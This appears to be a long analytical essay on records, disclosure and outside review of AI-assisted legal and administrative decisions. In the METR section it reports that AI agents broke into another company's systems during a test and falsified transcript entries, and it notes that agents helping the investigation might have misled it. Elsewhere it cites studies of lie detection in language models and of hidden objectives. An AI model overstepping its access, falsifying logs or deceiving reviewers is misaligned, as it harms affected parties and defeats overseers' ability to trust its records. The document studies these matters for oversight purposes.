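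gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation improved predictions more than one from a different model that had given the same answer.

However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Nobody in this experiment was selecting explanations to win a case, so those an agency offers in an appeal could be worse.

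A reviewer can still use an explanation to decide what to test. If the agency's model attributes the omission to the age of the specialist's letter, an expert can change the date and run the model again. The evidence is the test result, which would be equally strong if the explanation had been a guess.

If a model's logged reasoning includes a remark that the official seemed to want a refusal, the claimant's lawyer has good grounds to ask for a test with a neutral prompt. But a log with nothing improper in it does little to help the agency, because logged reasoning so often omits what changed the answer.

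### Statements a reviewer can check

Some systems are simple enough to need no separate explanation. Suppose the agency pays claims that score at least 15 points, and it gave the claimant 8 for difficulty walking, 4 for washing and 0 for stairs. The judge can check that these total 12. She can also see that the dispute is over the score for stairs. If the specialist's letter justifies 4 points for stairs, the total is 16 and the claim succeeds.

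When a rule adds up points, the total is certain, but the points are still someone's judgement and the rule may be unfair. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate than complicated ones with explanations attached, but they knew of no research that had tested this where the parties were opponents.

The judge can check a precise citation just as easily, whoever or whatever wrote it, by reading the page.

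Reasons the decision-maker recorded at the time are harder to verify, since people also justify decisions they have already made. But if an anchored hash fixes their date, the agency cannot have adapted them to the claimant's arguments. The judge can check Official 2291's recorded reason for the refusal against the letter on page 112, which contradicts it, without knowing anything about the model.

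## What the record-keeper must disclose and may withhold

The judge in the disability appeal found the expired waiver only because the agency had recorded it. A manager who reads the ruling might decide to record less. Axon's product manager gave a similar reason for not saving the original drafts of police reports.

A chief executive's use of ChatGPT helped his company lose a Delaware lawsuit. According to the March 2026 opinion in *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* from the Delaware Courts, the games publisher Krafton had bought a studio and forecast that it would owe a further $191.8 million if the studio's next game sold well. A colleague warned the chief executive, Kim, that dismissing the studio's leaders for cause would not cancel the payment. Kim turned to ChatGPT, which replied that the payment would be "difficult to cancel". Van Ness Feldman's *AI in the Courtroom and the Boardroom* reports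 that Kim later admitted deleting the relevant logs. But a strategy document that ChatGPT had generated came out in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. The court quoted it at length as evidence that Krafton had invented its reasons for the dismissals. If anything in the deleted conversation would have made the document look less damaging, Krafton could no longer show it.

An organisation can instead keep the whole record and claim a legal ground for withholding part of it. The main grounds are legal privilege, the secrecy of deliberations, trade secrets and personal data.

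### Heppner and Warner

US law protects people preparing for a legal dispute in two ways. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared for an expected lawsuit. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges reached opposite results on whether a person could withhold conversations with a chatbot.

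The defendant in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) was an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. Once he knew he was a target, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and the FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it searched his home. Judge Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not apply, for three reasons:

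- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy let it train on them and disclose them to third parties, including regulators.
- Heppner had not used Claude on his lawyers' instructions, and giving them the documents afterwards could not make the documents privileged.

Rakoff also rejected work-product protection because, in his view, it exists mainly to protect lawyers' thinking. He suggested that privilege might have applied if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude.

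In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (Patti, 2026), a woman without a lawyer sued two companies for employment discrimination. The companies demanded everything about her use of AI in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Patti denied the request because it came after the deadline. He added that the material was in any case irrelevant and protected as work product. Using a chatbot did not forfeit that protection, because a party loses it by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way likely to reach one, and chatbots "are tools, not persons".

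The facts explain part of the difference. Warner was representing herself, whereas Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. Sharing a communication with an outsider also usually destroys attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection survives most disclosures. The judges still disagree on whether a party's own notes can be work product when no lawyer asked for them, and probably on whether typing something into a chatbot counts as sharing it with anyone.

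No appeals court appears to have chosen between them. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) finds Rakoff's ruling on work product surprising. Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association, and Shlomo Klapper, whose company builds AI for courts, argue that he was wrong about privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends his ruling.

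Neither ruling would help the benefits agency much, because Official 2291 wrote her prompt to decide a claim, not to seek legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. If the agency's lawyers later ask a model to find weaknesses in the claimant's appeal, the agency will have a much better case for withholding those prompts.

### Prompts behind an expert's report

An expert witness has even less room to withhold prompts. In a pollution case against Shell, the Conservation Law Foundation relied on a report by Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard. Her assistant had used GPT-4o to choose which documents she should read. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) calls this apparently the first federal decision of its kind.

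The foundation objected that the order demanded material that did not exist, according to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. A district judge still upheld the order in November. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) explains that the judge treated the prompts as part of "the basis" for the expert's opinions, which the rules require her report to disclose. The foundation has until 18 December to comply, but nobody kept a complete record of the prompts.

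That rule applies only to expert reports. But the reasoning fits the disability claim well, because the prompt also determined what the official read.

### Secrecy of deliberations

US agencies can often withhold the opinions and advice that officials exchange before a decision. Patti notes in *Warner* that this privilege might not cover factual summaries. The summary of the claimant's medical file is supposed to be factual, so an agency would struggle to withhold it. A prompt asking for the best arguments for refusal would look more like deliberation.

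The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues that the public is as entitled to see prompts as to know which people helped make a policy, because prompts help determine a chatbot's answers. The coalition campaigns for open government, and its argument is as much about what the law should require as about what it does require.

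Arbitrators have a stronger claim to secrecy. A prompt such as "Is the respondent's limitation argument convincing?" reveals what an arbitrator doubted and when. On a tribunal of three, the log may also reveal how a colleague was leaning, and one arbitrator should not be able to waive secrecy for the other two. Yet the Quebec arbitrator needed his draft and prompts to answer the charge that he had delegated his decision.

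Much of a log, including the name of the tool, the time of each use and the source of each checked citation, could go to the parties without revealing anyone's view of the case. The text of prompts and drafts needs more protection. An arbitrator who types that text into a public chatbot may already have weakened the claim to secrecy, if a court extended Rakoff's reasoning about privacy policies to deliberations. Patti's view of chatbots as tools supports the opposite conclusion.

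Judges are not parties to appeals against their own decisions and do not normally give evidence in them, so a judge's log may never reach the appeal court, even if it would clear the judge. The court administration could keep the log and let a senior judge from another court inspect it if a party produces real evidence of delegation, such as the chatbot's message left in the Argentine judgment.

### Trade secrets and personal data

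Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold a model's weights than to withhold a prompt. A reviewer rarely needs to read the weights, and competitors would learn little from a prompt such as an instruction to summarise a file in two pages. Secret scoring criteria, like those in the grant-evaluation design, are a harder case. If a secret is genuine, the court can examine it without giving it to the other side, as the Court of Justice required in the Austrian phone contract case.

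The agency can hardly cite privacy to keep the claimant's own medical details from her. If the log also contains other claimants' details, the agency can usually remove those and disclose the rest.

US courts give little weight to a chatbot user's privacy. Rakoff quotes a January 2026 ruling in copyright litigation against OpenAI that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations that they voluntarily disclosed to a chatbot and that the company keeps in the normal course of business. That reasoning applies better to an official's instructions than to a claimant's medical file attached to them, because the claimant never chose to give her file to the chatbot.

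### Sealed logs, private inspection and selective disclosure

Suppose an arbitrator's log has 40 entries, each containing a prompt and its answer, and the losing party alleges that a model decided the case. There are several ways to test the allegation without publishing the log.

The arbitrator could put a short statement in the award, naming the tool, the tasks and the checks, and deposit the full log under seal with the arbitral institution. An anchored hash would make it possible to detect any change to the log after the day of the award. The institution also needs a way to decrypt the log, or the arbitrator could block an inspection by losing the key. To stop every losing party from demanding the log, the court could require some sign of a problem first, such as an invented case or a fact that nobody put in evidence.

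A judge could read the log alone, which lawyers call *in camera* inspection. Patti did this in *Warner* with two of the companies' internal investigation reports before ruling that they could withhold them. The weakness is that the losing party, who knows the case best, cannot point out what the judge has missed. A neutral expert could reduce this problem by answering questions that both sides had agreed:

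- Did a draft containing the conclusion exist before the first prompt?
- Did any prompt ask which side should win?
- Which paragraphs of the award closely match the model's text?

The expert could report the answers without quoting the log. A former arbitrator would do this job better than a software engineer, since the hard part is recognising when someone who asks a model a question is letting it make the decision.

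Selective disclosure reveals only chosen entries, with Merkle proofs that they belong to the anchored log. If the arbitrator chooses which entries to reveal, she can disclose the one in which she asked the AI for supporting cases and withhold the one in which she asked it who should win. The proof for the disclosed entry would still pass because that entry is genuine.

Letting the other side choose helps less than it might seem. If two of the 40 entries are damaging and the losing party picks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one is

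1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 0.44

The party can better choose which entries to open if it first sees an index with the time, length and type of each one. A long prompt sent an hour before the first draft would be an obvious choice. The anchored record must also fix the total number of entries, or the arbitrator could leave two of the 40 out of the index. With only 40 entries, though, I would have the expert read them all. Selective disclosure is more useful for a benefits agency whose log covers thousands of claimants, because the agency can prove one claimant's entries without exposing anyone else's.

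A US litigant who deliberately discloses selected entries from a privileged record may also have to disclose the rest on the same subject if fairness requires it.

### Litigation holds and destroyed records

A litigation hold is an instruction to stop deleting anything relevant to a dispute. In US courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a party knows, or should know, that the evidence may matter to a lawsuit. That can be well before the lawsuit starts. The duty overrides the organisation's normal deletion schedule.

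Subject to Inquiry's *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026) explains that, under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a court asks whether a party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the data and whether it can be replaced from another source. If the loss harmed the opponent, the court can order measures to repair the harm. It can infer that the lost data was unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only if the party meant to deprive the opponent of the evidence. Courts do not appear to have settled which steps are reasonable for AI records.

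Delaware's rule is stricter because recklessness is enough for the inference, according to *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies* (Delaware Litigation, 2026). In May 2026, Delaware's Court of Chancery imposed sanctions over lost Signal messages in a case about the merger of World Wrestling Entertainment. *From Signal to ChatGPT* (Stuhlmiller and Guarnera, 2026) reports that key participants had changed their message-retention settings after receiving litigation holds. A hold on AI records therefore has to cover automatic deletion settings, including any on accounts that staff opened themselves.

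Gregory Harp, an Alabama lawyer, did himself much more harm by deleting his ChatGPT log than the log was likely to do. According to the order in *Miller v. Regions Bank* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2026), he filed a brief containing four invented quotations and then said that no AI had written "a single word" of it. On 20 April the judge ordered him to submit his ChatGPT history for private inspection. Three days later Harp cancelled the account and collected a refund of $5.27. He told the court that he had tried "in good faith" to recover the account.

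Emails from OpenAI exposed the timing and showed that Harp had bought a paid subscription four days before filing the brief, although he had told the judge he used the free version. The judge inferred that the missing history would have shown that ChatGPT wrote the quotations. He publicly reprimanded Harp, removed him from the case, referred him to the licensing authorities and suspended him from practice for six months, according to eDiscovery Today's *Career-Altering Sanctions Imposed on Counsel for Deleting ChatGPT Account* (2026). The judge treated the cover-up as much more serious than the invented quotations.

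A supplier may keep a conversation after the user deletes it. In 2025, a court in copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted at users' request or under privacy laws, according to the National Law Review.

The benefits agency should keep records until some time after the last date for an appeal, and suspend deletion for any claim as soon as the claimant challenges the decision. It must also tell its supplier to suspend deletion, because the supplier may be deleting its own copies on a different schedule. Other claimants' records can still be deleted on their normal dates.

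### Whether keeping nothing is safer

The inference against Harp required bad faith, so an organisation might prefer never to create the log. In a regulatory inspection, that approach works only if no rule requires the log, as is the case for many AI systems until the EU's logging duties begin.

On appeal, the result depends on which records survive. In *Mehrara*, Canada's immigration department lost because of the officer's final reasons, not because it had deleted the working notes. In the humanities grants case, gaps in the government's record led the judge to let the plaintiffs gather their own evidence, and that evidence did far more damage. An agency without records also cannot show that its official read page 112, even if she did.

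Keeping no records is least risky in enforcement review, where the challenger bears the burden of proof and a court has little reason to look beyond a tidy award. An arbitrator who let a model decide the case is safer without a log. A careful arbitrator loses nothing by not keeping one, unless something in the award raises suspicion.

When an award is overturned, the party that won the arbitration suffers most. In Quebec, a health authority lost an award in its favour because of citations it had not written, and it had no access to the drafts that might have helped defend them. Parties who expect to win therefore have good reason to require a sealed log in the first procedural order, before either side knows whom the log will help.

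## How well outside reviewers do with the records they are given

A sealed log protects an honest arbitrator's award only if the person who opens it can tell a sound record from a faulty one. Few studies have directly tested whether reviewers can do this. The clearest evidence comes from New York, where two public bodies read the same documents and reached very different conclusions.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

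New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that let software strongly influence whom they hire or promote. Each year they must have an independent auditor test the software for bias and must publish a summary of the results. The city department that enforces the law checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's auditors checked the same documents and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

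Both bodies read the same documents, so the difference came from the reviewers. The department could have used its enforcement workbook and asked the city's technology office for help, but the Comptroller found that it did neither. None of the 17 potential problems is a proven violation, and auditors looking for weak enforcement had some reason to count generously. The Comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department.

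Neither body could check an audit that an employer had not published. Gerchick (2025) looked for every public report and found 44, covering 116 bias audits. It found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. Some of the other companies may be breaking the law, and others may use software that influences their decisions too little for the law to apply, but an outsider usually can't tell which.

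### Inspections of financial auditors

Financial auditors are themselves outside reviewers of a company's accounts, and the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspects their files. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the latest figures for the six largest firms:

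| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

Results are worse for audits of brokerage firms. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

These rates probably overstate how often auditors fail, because inspectors mostly choose riskier audits. A deficiency also does not necessarily mean the company's accounts are wrong, as PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG. Even so, trained reviewers working to detailed standards often reach conclusions that their own files do not support.

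The drop to 8% may have as much to do with the inspectors as with the auditors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains it at 1 in 14,000. Since the previous inspections, the government had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Firms can also challenge a draft report in private before the public sees it. The post describes its suspicion of lax inspection as speculative, since better audits could also explain the drop. The rate alone cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody knows how many faults the inspectors missed.

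### Audit records made with AI help

In the shopping chatbot experiment by Park and colleagues, the 71 auditors were students, most of whom had never done such testing. With AI help, they chose the same type of failure as the AI detector in 264 of the 275 cases it flagged, and submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. They rated 43% of the chatbot's responses as high or critical risk when they had AI help, and 14% when they did not.

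The students may have provoked worse responses with AI help, or they may have adopted the detector's view of how bad the responses were. No independent expert judged the conversations, so the same doubt applies to the students' higher success rate with AI help.

Four people who evaluate AI systems in online retail then worked from the students' records. They could see which failures the students had reported and open the conversation behind each one. They still could not establish several things they wanted to know before acting:

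- who had taken part, and what the broad label "safety" included
- whether a failure came from the model or from a missing filter around it
- whether the same attack would work again after a fix
- whether the AI agents that suggested attacks and flagged failures were reliable and up to date

Park and colleagues recommend that the record identify what an AI agent wrote, what the auditor changed, and which versions of the tested system and the auditing agents produced the result. The same advice applies to a tribunal's expert who uses a model to search a long decision record. But four interviews are a small sample, and the practitioners interviewed wanted to improve a product rather than overturn a decision. The researchers did not score whether the practitioners' conclusions were correct.

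*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers outside reviewers a more complete method. It consists of a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions, a rubric for rating each stage of a system's development and use, and a report template. The researchers tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method is usable and finds problems specific to each system.

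Two real systems cannot provide a detection rate because the number of faults in them is unknown. The method also relies partly on interviews with the people who built and run the system, and a hostile reviewer would discount their answers.

### How much access a reviewer needs

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how an audit improves as the auditor gets more access to a model's internal values, more queries to the model, and more computing power. Small neural networks served as the auditors in three tasks.

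In the first task, the auditor estimated how differently a model treated two groups. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditor had enough computing power, while access to internal values cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. If a company refuses to give an auditor internal access, the auditor could therefore ask for more queries instead.

That trade fails in the second task, in which a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50 on a detection scale that runs up to 1, no better than guessing, however many queries or how much computing power it had. Seeing the model's raw score and all its internal layers raised the average to about 0.69. A claimant whose record contains only "refused" is in the first auditor's position. A written summary would help her more,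 because she could compare it with her own file.

The third task was to detect lies by four language models. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations but no internal access. It scored 0.92 with 100 conversations and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and access to that layer. The best-equipped auditors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not trained on.

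The first two tasks used small models and artificial data, so the figures are a poor guide to any particular dispute. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise with human auditors, in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while one that could only send it queries did not.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

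In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, then sent two staff and a contractor to OpenAI's offices for six days in total to answer seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they worked from OpenAI's logs.

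OpenAI gave the outside reviewers 1.2 million log entries, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. The reviewers also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves.

METR checked whether the data OpenAI gave it was complete. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that selection, OpenAI supplied 1,196 from a broader search. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript that had produced each one. It concluded that agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts had gaps, so METR estimated that it held slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity.

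With this material, METR could establish which models had almost certainly taken part, what instructions they had received and the order of the main events. It was less sure of other things:

- **Whether the logs were accurate.** METR had OpenAI's word that nobody had redacted the transcripts. The agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of them. METR found only small, obvious cases but could not rule out better ones.
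- **When each action happened.** The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.
- **Whether its own analysis was right.** Nobody could read so much text in six days. METR gave most of the work to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. They wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a chart. METR could not exclude the possibility that they had misled it.

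The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

METR admits that it knew while drafting its report that it might discourage companies from inviting outside reviewers, and that this affected some of its judgement calls. It stands by its conclusions. A claimant's lawyer would not have had this concern, but OpenAI would have been very unlikely to invite one.

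### Evaluators' terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR (2026) published about GPT-5.6 Sol. Later terms give evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and publish its own results. In November, OpenAI described its arrangements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

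| | OpenAI, August investigation | Anthropic, from October | OpenAI, from November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Three researchers | Six METR staff, with separate arrangements for others | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Six days on site, with data that OpenAI supplied | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information, except the general scope and terms | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information |
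| Control over publication | OpenAI commented on drafts | No veto | OpenAI may ask for a delay |

The Anthropic column relies on Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) for the lack of a veto and on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) for the redactions. On paper, Anthropic gives METR the widest access and keeps the narrowest right to redact. But "sensitive" and "confidential" can both be read broadly or narrowly, so much depends on how each company uses them.

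An episode from August shows why access to the private record matters. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in the private version, which METR read. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with the private version could have made that correction, and the public still has to trust METR about much of the evidence.

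SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate. That rules out an obvious conflict, but a reviewer who trusts nobody involved would also want someone other than the company to choose the evaluator.

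### A mock hostile review

An organisation can find out how its records would fare before there is a dispute, by paying an unconnected expert to attack them. Planted errors can show whether officials notice a bad summary, and here they would show whether an outsider can find a fault from the record alone. The benefits agency could run the test like this:

1. An outside body picks 40 closed claims at random and copies their decision records.
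2. It plants one fault in each of 20 copies and leaves the other 20 alone.
3. A lawyer who handles benefits appeals gets up to three hours with each record and may not contact the agency's staff. Her fee rises with every real fault she finds and falls with every false alarm.
4. The outside body compares her findings with its list and notes how long each one took.

With invented results, the score might be:

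| Planted fault | Found | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Summary changed after the agency had lodged that day's hash | 4 of 4 | 5 minutes |
| Page missing from the text the model received | 4 of 4 | 40 minutes |
| Approval that had expired before the decision | 3 of 4 | 70 minutes |
| Recorded check that the cited page contradicts | 3 of 4 | 95 minutes |
| Extra model run that nobody logged | 0 of 4 | None found |

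She found 14 of 20, or 70%, although with so few records her true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. What she missed or found slowly is more useful to know than the total. She could not have found the unlogged runs, because nothing in the record pointed to them. The agency could add the supplier's usage record and repeat the test with new claims. The slow findings suggest that the index needs work.

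Suppose she also objected to six of the 20 untouched records. The outside body has to investigate all six, because a record can contain a real fault that nobody planted. If two of the objections prove correct, the agency has learned of two mistakes. The other four are false alarms, a rate of 22% among the 18 sound records. A high rate would mean that sound decisions look suspicious on paper and would be expensive to defend.

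Researchers and regulators have tried most parts of this test separately:

| Part of the test | What people have tried | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults | Brandes damaged 164 versions of invented decision records. Goyal and colleagues planted false responses | Software did the checking in both |
| A second, unconnected reader | The Comptroller rechecked the city's 32 companies, and PCAOB inspectors recheck audits | Nobody knew the true number of faults |
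| False alarms | Dai and colleagues counted them when comparing a ledger with agents' logs | A count for human readers of decision records |
| Time | Park and colleagues gave each student 12 minutes with AI help and 12 without | The time a reader needs to find a given fault |
| An invitation to attack | Twitter invited the public to look for bias in its image-cropping software in 2021 | An attack on the record of a decision |

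No published trial appears to have combined them, with a person paid to attack the records of AI-assisted decisions that contain known faults.

The results would also depend on which faults were planted. The lie detectors that did well on familiar lies did much worse on new ones, and a record designed to expose five kinds of planted fault could similarly fail to expose other kinds. The outside body should therefore change the faults each time and take some from real appeals that the agency lost.

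A bad score could help the next claimant if her lawyer obtained it. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their bias audits under legal privilege, and an agency could try the same with its scores. But if the agency later wanted to show a tribunal a good score, it might have to disclose the bad ones too.
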